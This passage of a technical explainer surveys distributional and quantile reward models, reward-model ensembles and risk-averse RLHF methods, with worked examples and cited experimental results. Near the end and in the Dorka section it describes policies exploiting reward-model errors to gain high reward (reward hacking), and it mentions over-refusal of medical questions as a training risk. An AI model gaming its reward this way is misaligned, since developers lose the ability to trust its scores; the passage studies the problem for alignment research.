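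Both losses assume the two scores are drawn independently, although a real rater judges both outputs in the same context. Suppose one rater scores everything generously and another harshly, but both always choose A over B because they find it slightly better. Their ratings of A differ widely, but the model can fit their choices only by predicting little variance. The predicted variance therefore reflects only disagreement that changes choices, and can be much smaller than the variance of the ratings people would give.

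Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea with outputs represented by numbers from 0 to 1. All raters valued an output *a* at *a* if it was below 0.8. If it was 0.8 or above, half the raters valued it at 2*a* and the other half at 0, so its mean value was still *a*. The ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which ranks the output at 1.0 level with the output at 0.45, even though the output at 1.0 has the highest mean value. The distributional models correctly predicted high variance for the outputs that divided raters.

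Disagreement can also reveal a failure that only some raters notice. In the earlier example, 30% of raters spotted a wrong drug dose, and the answer got a learned score of +0.05, slightly above a steady answer. If raters also compare it with an annoying refusal that scores −4.6, a single score of +0.05 predicts that the wrong dose will win 99% of the time. But the 30% who spot the error will prefer even the refusal, so the wrong dose will win only about 70% of the time. A model with one score per output can't fit the win rates against both the steady answer and the refusal, but a categorical model can, by giving the wrong dose a 30% chance of a very low score.

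This only works if raters compare the answer with outputs of varied quality, including bad ones, and if the reward model can recognise similar errors in new text. Even then, the labels show that some raters put the answer at the bottom, but not how far below the others it belongs.

### A test with conflicting labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test with real text from HH-RLHF, which contains both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An ordinary reward model trained on both doesn't receive the rater's criterion as input. In the original data, the model could often infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts came from red-teaming. They therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels agreed with theirs 63% of the time.

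They fitted reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. They measured how often the reward models scored the unsafe response higher, and how often the models agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

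| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
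| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A standard reward model preferred the unsafe response in 47 pairs (25.1%). Using the low quantile of a categorical model instead reduced this to 25 pairs (13.4%), while helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points. The categorical model's mean did worse than the standard model, so the improvement came from using the quantile.

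The quantile helps because an unsafe answer wins comparisons judged for helpfulness and loses those judged for harmlessness. Suppose its predicted reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe answer's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is about −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the safe answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models on existing responses and didn't train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy trained with the quantile would produce unsafe answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the unsafe response in just 3.7% of pairs, so a developer who knows which criterion each rater used could take the simpler option of fitting two separate models and combining their scores.

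A 0.01 quantile for one output describes the harshest 1% of judgments about it, while a policy's tail risk concerns its worst outputs. The quantile helps identify a bad output when raters disagree about it. If all raters reject the output, the mean is already low and the distribution adds nothing. If none of them notices the flaw, both the quantile and the mean are too high.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs:

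r² = Var( μ(A) ) / ( Var( μ(A) ) + E[ s(A)² ] ).

The r² statistic expresses the variance equation from the start as a share. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both, so mixing the criteria increased the share of variance that came from disagreement. The categorical model gave lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, perhaps partly because its training included a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities.

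However, r² gives equal weight to every output in a dataset. If the outputs were random samples from one policy for one prompt, Var(μ(A)) would be the policy spread in the reward model's units. When the dataset contains answers to thousands of prompts, including unsafe answers collected on purpose, Var(μ(A)) measures the spread of that dataset rather than the policy spread.

### Fixing the level and scale with two thresholds

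The mean-and-variance model is an example of a Gaussian reward model. Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise labels leave two of its features undetermined. One is the level, or zero point, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The other is the scale. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes no choice probability, because the multiplier cancels in

( μ(A) − μ(B) ) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ).

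The level and scale could even differ from one prompt to the next.

The unknown multiplier matters when a developer penalises variance. Suppose output A has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and output B has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer subtracts half the variance from the mean, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375, so A ranks higher. Multiplying all rewards by 4 leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but A now scores −4 and B scores 0, so B ranks higher. Ranking by a fixed quantile avoids this problem because every quantile is multiplied by the same number, but comparisons between prompts remain arbitrary.

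Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding labels on single outputs. Each label records whether an output clears one of two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, where τ₂ is higher. These could separate bad, normal and good answers, for example. If a share qₖ of judgments put the output above threshold τₖ, then

qₖ = Φ( (μ − τₖ) / s ).

Let zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the point on the standard normal curve with a share qₖ below it. The two thresholds give two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

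s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁.

In the next table, the thresholds are −1 for an acceptable answer and +1 for a good one.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged acceptable or better | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Judged good | 50% | 50% |
| z₁ and z₂ | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Standard deviation s | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |
| Mean μ | −1 + 1 × 2 = 1 | −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.01 quantile | −1.3 | −8.3 |

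In a direct comparison, raters would choose each output half the time, but the threshold labels show that B is far more divisive. They also rule out other scales. If A's mean and standard deviation were both 2, raters would call it acceptable in only 93.3% of judgments and good in 69.1%.

The thresholds are much less useful for severe failures. Practically nobody would call a failure at −20 or −2,000 acceptable, so the labels barely distinguish the two. If all the labels for an output fall below both thresholds, the equations have no unique solution. A third threshold at "could cause serious injury" would help identify the worst outputs, but someone would still have to assign it a number, perhaps using the lottery questions that fix a cardinal scale. B's quantile of −8.3 is also an extrapolation, since the labels show only that 30.9% of judgments fall below −1 and the rest comes from assuming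 a normal curve.

In simulations, the model with two thresholds recovered the known means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four real datasets with several votes per comparison. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for a Gaussian model without thresholds and 78.4% to 82.1% for Gaussian models with thresholds. But on PPE-P, a second benchmark, Bradley-Terry reached 59.3%, while two of the threshold models reached 56.3% and 58.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, thresholds made almost no difference on RewardBench.

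Fang and colleagues made all the threshold labels for these datasets with other AI models. They scored every output with either Skywork, a public reward model, or one of two versions of the language model DeepSeek, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger reward model. Copying can't explain all of it, because one model trained with labels from DeepSeek-Flash reached 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for DeepSeek-Flash itself.

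Each output got only one verdict per threshold, which is a more serious problem for measuring disagreement because the threshold labels could not show whether people disagreed about an output. The equations need the share of judgments above each threshold, and measuring that share directly would require several people to judge the same outputs.

The fitted standard deviations were still useful for choosing answers. Fang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per prompt and picked the one with the highest predicted reward at a given quantile. Using lower quantiles led to better choices on average, as scored by a larger reference reward model.

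### Quantile reward models

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, takes a more direct route and learns the distribution from absolute scores. The training data rate answers on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code style. For each attribute, the model learns 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95. To estimate quantile τ, it predicts a value q for each answer and pays the following loss when the recorded score is v:

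τ · (v − q) if v ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − v) if v < q.

At τ = 0.05, the loss penalises each point of overestimation 19 times as heavily as each point of underestimation. The best prediction is therefore low enough that only 5% of scores for similar answers fall below it.

A second network, called a gating network, reads the prompt and decides how much weight g each attribute deserves. The final quantile is the weighted sum

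Q(τ) = Σₘ gₘ · Qₘ(τ).

Pairwise labels train only the gating network, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the final distribution. They affect how it combines the attributes, while the spread within each attribute comes entirely from the absolute scores.

Adding quantiles in this way can hide a conflict between attributes. Suppose everyone agrees that an answer is perfectly helpful, with a score of 1, and completely unsafe, with a score of 0. With equal weights, every quantile of the final distribution is 0.5, so the model predicts no spread. A mixture of the two distributions would give a 50% chance each of 0 and 1. In the jailbreak test, the low quantile was useful because of this kind of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

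The lowest quantile is 0.05, so the model also doesn't distinguish an answer that raters would condemn 1% of the time from one they would never condemn. Dorka rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so the worst failure can't score far below a merely poor answer.

The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single values. Dorka also trained two policies on prompts from HH-RLHF. One used the mean of the predicted distribution as its reward, and the other used the average of −e^(−λr) over the distribution, which penalises low scores heavily. The second policy had higher predicted quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean.

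This is encouraging evidence that training can steer a policy away from divisive outputs. But the same model supplied the rewards and measured the result, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors could also have looked better. Also, the quantiles describe the predicted range of scores for individual answers, so they don't show how bad the policy's worst answers were.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) provides a more independent check by comparing predicted distributions with several people's ratings of the same outputs in HelpSteer2. The model predicted distributions with more than one peak more often when an output's ratings were polarised. A reward model can therefore learn real information about rater disagreement, although this test doesn't involve a policy's spread either.

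### Disagreement between reward models

Ensembles address a different problem, that the estimated mean may be wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured how much ten reward models disagreed after training on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. In each of RewardBench's four categories, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer was above 3.81, which is a standard deviation of nearly 2. A score change of that size is enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 88%.

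Part of that variance could be harmless, since two reward models that differ by a constant make identical predictions. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and found that it varied substantially too.

The ten models weren't fully independent, because Banerjee and colleagues trained one model, froze almost all of it, and trained ten small output layers on top. Mistakes in the frozen part would affect all ten, so the measured disagreement could easily be too low. But the output layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variance may be left over from their starting values.

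Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is a moderately good warning of errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports on an ensemble of five models that predict which of two outputs is better, each trained on different prompts. The ensemble was right about 92.0% of the pairs in the tenth of the data where its members disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. When a wrong prediction and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher variance 67% of the time.

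*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) suggests caution about using disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty. Two reward models were trained on labels from a third, the "gold" model, whose scores served as the truth. Disagreement between the two had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05) on ordinary samples from a fine-tuned language model, but a correlation of −0.70 on samples from a model trained to fool a reward model.

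Ensembles therefore seem best at spotting strange outputs that training has driven far from the labelled data. But a wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer looks much like that data. If most raters overlooked such errors, every member of the ensemble would learn from the same misleading labels and could confidently give the answer a good score.

### Turning uncertainty into a lower score

Developers can use an ensemble to make training more cautious by lowering the reward for outputs on which its members disagree. Common rules use the lowest of the members' scores, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives both rules from one formula.

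They imagine an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution p of an output's reward with a worse distribution Q, but must pay for moving away from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ].

A large β makes changes expensive, so the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst score, and the result approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to

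r̃ = μ − σ² / (2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −4. The mean is 0.8 and the sample variance is 6.4.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus σ² / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| 2 | −1.14 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −5.60 |

With β at 0.5, the simplified formula gives a value below the ensemble's lowest score, −4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

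They use the same β that sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the developer doesn't have to choose another number. They acknowledge that the value controlling how far the policy can move needn't equal the value controlling how much the developer distrusts the reward model.

Applied to each output separately, this formula ranks outputs in the same order as the average of −e^(−λr) that Dorka used, if λ = 1/β. The formula works for any distribution of scores, so the developer has to keep track of what the distribution represents. Hahami and colleagues intend p to represent uncertainty about the reward model, and stress that the variance must match the reward model's actual errors. If p represented rater disagreement, the formula would penalise controversial answers even if the reward model had measured the disagreement accurately.

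Either way, the result is still one number per output, and averaging those numbers in training can't penalise policy spread.

### What it would take to predict policy spread

No distributional reward model or ensemble of this kind predicts policy spread by itself. The same reward model could score both the steady model and the second model, and it would predict the same distribution for a given text whichever of them wrote it. If every rater scored the failure at −2,000, a perfect distributional reward model would predict −2,000 with no variance, whether the failure occurred once in ten outputs or once in a million.

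To estimate policy spread, a developer also has to sample many outputs from the policy and score them. Across the samples for a prompt, the average of s² estimates rater disagreement and the variance of μ estimates policy spread. Both estimates depend on the quality of the reward model. Errors that vary from output to output will make the policy look more variable than it is, while scoring failures too leniently will make it look less variable.

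The second effect is very large in the two-model example. Suppose raters disagree about every output with a variance of 1. With true scores, the second model's total variance is about 4,001, and nearly all of it is policy spread. If raters rejected the failure 99.9% of the time, the reward model would learn a score of −6.9 for it, and policy spread would appear to be only 0.06. The developer would then conclude that about 94% of the variance came from disagreement among raters.

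Developers could train a separate model that reads only the prompt and predicts the distribution of scores across the policy's outputs. Dorka suggests combining quantile reward models with reinforcement learning methods that estimate a distribution of future rewards, which would provide such a prediction. Developers would have to train the predictor on the policy's own samples and update it whenever the policy changed. They would also need a scale that extends low enough to separate a poor answer from a catastrophic one, which requires severity judgments from people who can recognise the failure.

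## Training a model to avoid its worst outputs

The second model has better learned scores than the steady model, so a developer choosing between the two would probably choose badly. The developer could instead train the second model to fail less often.

### What ordinary training already does

The usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best possible policy is

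π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, puts this in terms of two outputs, A and B:

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

Suppose the second model is the reference policy and its raters rejected the failure 99.9% of the time. The reward model scores the failure at −6.9 and an ordinary answer at +1, a gap of 7.9. At β = 1, the odds of failure shrink by a factor of e^7.9, or about 2,700, so the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.7 million. At β = 5, the factor is e^1.58, or about 4.9, and the failure rate falls to 1 in 4,850.

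These failure rates can be low enough even though the learned score greatly understates how bad the failure is. If the failure's true score is −2,000, a model that fails once in 2.7 million outputs has a true mean of almost +1 and a true CVaR at 1% of +0.93, both better than the steady model's. A model that fails once in 4,850 outputs still has a positive mean, +0.59, but its CVaR is −40. A developer who cares about the worst 1% would need β below about 1.5.

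Removing a rare failure also requires very little change from the reference policy, and the rarer the failure, the smaller the change. If the reference policy fails 0.1% of the time, a policy that never fails but otherwise matches it has a KL divergence from it of −log(0.999), or about 0.001.

However, the calculation assumes that the reward model gives the failure a low score. If only 30% of raters spot a wrong drug dose, answers containing it get a learned score of about +0.05, and training at β = 1 reduces such answers from 1 in 1,000 outputs to only about 1 in 2,600. If the reward model scored them above ordinary answers, training would make them more common.

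The model must also encounter the failure during training, or learn to avoid it from similar outputs. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of failure and training takes plain gradient steps on the expected reward. The gradient against the failure is then proportional to how often it occurs, so each halving of the failure rate takes twice as long as the one before. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.7 million would take about 2,700 times as long as going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, even if the KL penalty didn't slow training further. Razin and colleagues' result about low reward variance describes the general form of this problem.

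Finally, the formula assumes that training can set each output's probability separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so what it learns from one prompt affects its responses to others. This helps if the network learns to check doses everywhere, but does harm if it can't tell right doses from wrong ones and learns to refuse every question about medicine.

### Training on the worst fraction

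A developer who doubts that ordinary training will deal with rare failures can train on CVaR instead. Sorting outputs to find the worst ones is awkward during training, so Liu and colleagues use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − Z, 0) ] }.

Here η is a threshold for the tail, and the second term subtracts a penalty for every outcome below it. The best threshold is the α-quantile. For the second model with true scores and α = 1%, that quantile is +1. One output in 1,000 is a failure that scores 2,001 below the threshold, so the average shortfall is 2.001 and the formula gives 1 − 100 × 2.001 = −199.1, the value found earlier.

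The steady model scores 0 at every risk level, so CVaR favours it wherever the second model's value is negative.

| Risk level α | Second model's CVaR, failure scored −6.9 | Second model's CVaR, failure scored −2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | +0.99 | −1.0 |
| 40% | +0.98 | −4.0 |
| 20% | +0.96 | −9.0 |
| 10% | +0.92 | −19.0 |
| 1% | +0.21 | −199.1 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | −2,000 |

With the learned score, CVaR favours the steady model only at risk levels below about 0.79%. A low enough risk level can make up for a score that penalises the failure too little, but the developer has to know roughly how rare the failure is to choose that level. At the same level, CVaR would penalise a spelling error just as heavily if it had the same learned score.

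During training, Liu and colleagues use a second network to predict the threshold for each prompt. They raise the threshold when fewer than a fraction α of the sampled outputs fall below it, and lower it when more do. In the policy's gradient, every output above the threshold has the same weight, however good it is. An output below the threshold has that weight reduced by its shortfall divided by α. Adding a constant to all the weights doesn't change the average gradient, so apart from an adjustment for the KL penalty, only the tail outputs affect what the policy learns. To expect one tail output per prompt, a developer needs ten samples at α = 10% and 1,000 at α = 0.1%.

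It also matters where the KL penalty goes. Liu and colleagues take the CVaR of

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

which is the reward minus each output's share of the penalty. This has a surprising consequence. At the ordinary optimum, a low-reward output has become rarer by exactly the amount needed to offset its low reward, so G equals β log Z(x) for every output. G then has no lower tail, and its CVaR equals its mean at every risk level. No policy's CVaR can exceed its own mean, and no policy has a higher mean of G than this one. The ordinary optimum is therefore also the CVaR optimum, whatever the value of α.

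Training on this version of CVaR can still produce a different policy if the network can't represent the optimum or if training stops early, and both are likely in practice. To change the optimum, a developer could take the CVaR of the reward alone and subtract the average penalty afterwards. In the two-model example, a risk level of 10% would then have the same effect as dividing β by ten. At β = 5, the failure rate would fall from 1 in 4,850 under ordinary training to about 1 in 7 billion.

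### Experiments with risk-averse training

Liu and colleagues build on Risk-Averse RLHF, the method that introduced CVaR into this kind of fine-tuning. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) sample a batch of prompts, generate an output for each, and update the policy using only the lowest-scoring outputs. For the first iterations they keep the whole batch, so that the policy also learns from successes, then gradually shrink the selection to the target fraction.

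They tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In one task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone. For the most negative prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. For GPT-J, the scores were −1.51 and −1.11, from a single run. In two other tasks, GPT-2 had to continue text without being toxic. On the worst prompts, its average score for avoiding toxicity rose from 1.69 to 2.06 in one task and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other.

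The rewards came from sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so these experiments can't show whether preference labels convey severity. They also measure a tail across prompts, because the method pools outputs to different prompts and the lowest scores in a batch come largely from the most hostile ones. A model that responded well to those prompts could still fail once in 1,000 outputs to an ordinary prompt. A batch of 100 outputs would include such a failure only about 10% of the time.

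Chaudhary and colleagues report that their policy did better than the ordinarily trained one across all prompts, not just the worst. This is odd because their method gives up average reward to reduce tail risk. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training had not reached its optimum, and concentrating on difficult prompts sped up learning.

Risk-Averse RLHF trains a policy for one fixed risk level. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single policy that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can choose a strict setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction. They trained it at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. A small network turns the risk level into a mixture of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

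The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with up to 8 billion. For a safety task, a public cost model scored the outputs, with higher scores meaning less harm. The next table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with the risk level in its prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
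| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

One adjustable policy did as well as the best fixed one. The policy trained at 10% also beat the one trained at 90% on the worst 80% of outputs, a measure close to the average, so here too focusing on the tail seems to have made training more effective overall. The film-review task showed more of a trade-off. Training at 10% instead of 90% raised the probability of a positive tone from 0.29 to 0.66 in the worst 20% of outputs, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.79 in the worst 80%. These results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25.

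Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on reward and cost models and that human judges might disagree. They also had Gemma 4, a language model, rate the safety of the answers. It rated the risk-conditioned policy above the original model almost every time on the safety task, and about level with policies trained separately for each risk level.

They found no accepted procedure for choosing α, in AI or elsewhere. Studies of energy systems often try values between 1% and 10%, while some behavioural researchers estimate α from people's choices. Lottery questions about AI outputs could supply such choices. The values of α in these experiments are too high to detect a one-in-a-thousand failure with a learned score of −6.9, since the second model's CVaR at 10% is still +0.92.

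### Limits on a separate cost

Another approach is to score harm separately. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which fits a reward model to helpfulness labels and a cost model to labels about harm alone. The developer then maximises expected reward, minus the usual penalty, on condition that the expected cost stays within a limit:

E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ.

During training, the developer subtracts λ times the cost c from the reward r, raising λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp( (r − λc) / β ), then rescales the results to sum to one. A harmful answer that scores well for helpfulness can therefore become rare if λ is large enough.

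The limit applies only to the average cost, so many harmless outputs can offset a harmful one. Suppose a harmless output has a learned cost of −1, a failure has a learned cost of 6.9 and the limit is 0. A policy could fail in about 12.7% of its outputs and still comply. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero and the cost model has little further influence.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Let Q_new(q) and Q_ref(q) be the q-quantiles of cost for the new and reference policies. If Q_new(q) is no higher than Q_ref(q) at every q, the new policy is at least as safe throughout the distribution, which would rule out a worse tail. This condition is a form of first-order stochastic dominance.

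Dominance is hard to impose directly, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a looser condition:

∫₀¹ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the gaps only at the quantiles where the new policy is better, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if its tail is worse. Suppose every output of the reference policy costs 0, while the new policy costs −20 on 999 of every 1,000 outputs and 20,000 on the remaining one. The integral is 0.999 × 20 = 19.98, well above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use, so the new policy satisfies RAD's constraint. Its average cost is +0.02, which would exceed the limit of −10 that they set for Safe RLHF.

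The unweighted constraint is always weaker than a limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the total of the gaps where the new policy is better minus the total of the gaps where it is worse. Any policy that lowers the average by κ therefore satisfies the constraint, but a policy can also satisfy it without lowering the average.

RAD can also weight the quantiles. Putting all the weight on the most costly 10% gives a version based on CVaR, but the policy in the example still passes with a value of 19.8, although the average cost of its worst 10% has risen from 0 to about 180. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least

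κ − ∫₀¹ w(q) · max( Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0 ) dq,

where w(q) is the weight on each quantile. The full improvement of κ is guaranteed only if the second term is zero. They write that this term typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the dominance results they report combine the gaps in both directions. A developer could rule out the problem by putting an upper limit on the second term as well.

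The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using reward and cost models fitted to the human labels in *BeaverTails*. The share of safe answers in the next table comes from the same cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful, with ties allowed.

| Method | Safe answers on *BeaverTails* | HarmBench: better than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: worse than Safe RLHF |
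|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before RLHF | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights brought no clear benefit, as one would expect from the argument about averages. Emphasising high costs helped, although the improvement over Safe RLHF on HarmBench was much smaller than Safe RLHF's improvement over the earlier model. CVaR weights gave a lower average cost for the worst 10% than Safe RLHF, but a somewhat higher overall average. So the looser condition can work in practice even though it offers no guarantee. The experiment doesn't show what happens to failures much rarer than one in ten.

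### Risk over tokens and over opponents

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures risk over the steps of writing an answer, so "risk-aware" here does not refer to bad outputs. At each position, the method compares the probabilities that the reference policy and the trained policy give to possible next tokens. It applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the log of their ratio and adds up the results along the answer.

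The method aims to stop the policy from drifting too far from the reference. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, it had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary DPO, and in other tests it usually kept the policy closer to the reference. But staying close doesn't by itself prevent harmful outputs that the reference already produces. If the reference policy gives a lethal dose once in 1,000 outputs, a policy that never drifts from it will do the same.

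*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt. The payoff is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. Ordinary methods of this kind average the payoff over the opponent's answers, whereas Horwitz and colleagues give extra weight to those that a given output does worst against. Their framework can also apply this kind of weighting to prompts, pairs of sampled outputs or groups of raters, but their main method applies it to the payoffs against the opponent's answers.

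This penalises an output that beats most alternatives but loses badly to a few. It barely affects a failure that loses to everything, because its average payoff is already close to zero. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with the risk-adjusted chance of winning in place of the reward. Since that chance lies between 0 and 1, training can reduce the odds of a failure relative to an ordinary answer by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As with the Borda count, how bad an answer is makes no difference once it always loses.

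In tests on prompts from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, an answer won only if a language model judge preferred it and a cost model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary version. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test used 100 samples and the standard deviations were about 10 points. The variance of the judge and cost model scores across responses was also three to five times lower for the risk-sensitive policies than for the starting model, and lower than for comparable policies trained without risk sensitivity.

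### The price of caution

Caution sometimes made the models less helpful. Chittepu and colleagues found that RAD won fewer comparisons on helpfulness than Safe RLHF when it used CVaR weights, a single high quantile or linearly rising weights. Other weightings did about as well as Safe RLHF, including the exponential one that performed well on HarmBench. Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in how often the judge preferred their policies' answers. A developer may therefore get some protection without a noticeable loss of helpfulness, but the strictest settings are the most likely to reduce it.

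The effects on language were small. In Chaudhary and colleagues' film-review experiment, the share of distinct words in GPT-2's output fell from 0.887 with ordinary RLHF to 0.874 with training against the worst outputs, while the share of distinct word pairs stayed the same. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. When they narrowed the training's focus from the worst 40% of outputs to the worst 20%, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

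The largest drawback is the number of samples required. When training targets the worst 1% of outcomes, 99% of the outputs a developer generates fall outside the tail. Horwitz and colleagues' bound on the amount of preference data needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% raises it a hundredfold. Training on a smaller tail also doesn't always work better in practice. On the worst 12.5% of random prompts, their policy trained with CVaR at 25% won 36.8% of the time, while the one trained at 12.5% won 30.8%.

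### Outputs that the reward model overrates

All of these methods depend on bad outputs getting low rewards or high costs. Training also pushes the policy toward high rewards, including mistaken ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. The paper examines whether the KL penalty is enough to keep the policy from exploiting X.

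The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true values are light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

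The proof works by moving a little probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability exp(−√t), a heavy-tailed distribution. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of e^(−100). A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.09. Exploiting a more extreme error takes even less divergence. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs gets the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.01.

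CVaR training doesn't reward a policy for producing an overrated output 0.1% of the time, because the best 0.1% of outputs don't enter the average of the worst 1%. But a policy that always produced the overrated output would also have an excellent CVaR. At β = 1, its reward of 10,000 would far outweigh its KL divergence of about 100, so it would be attractive under either objective.

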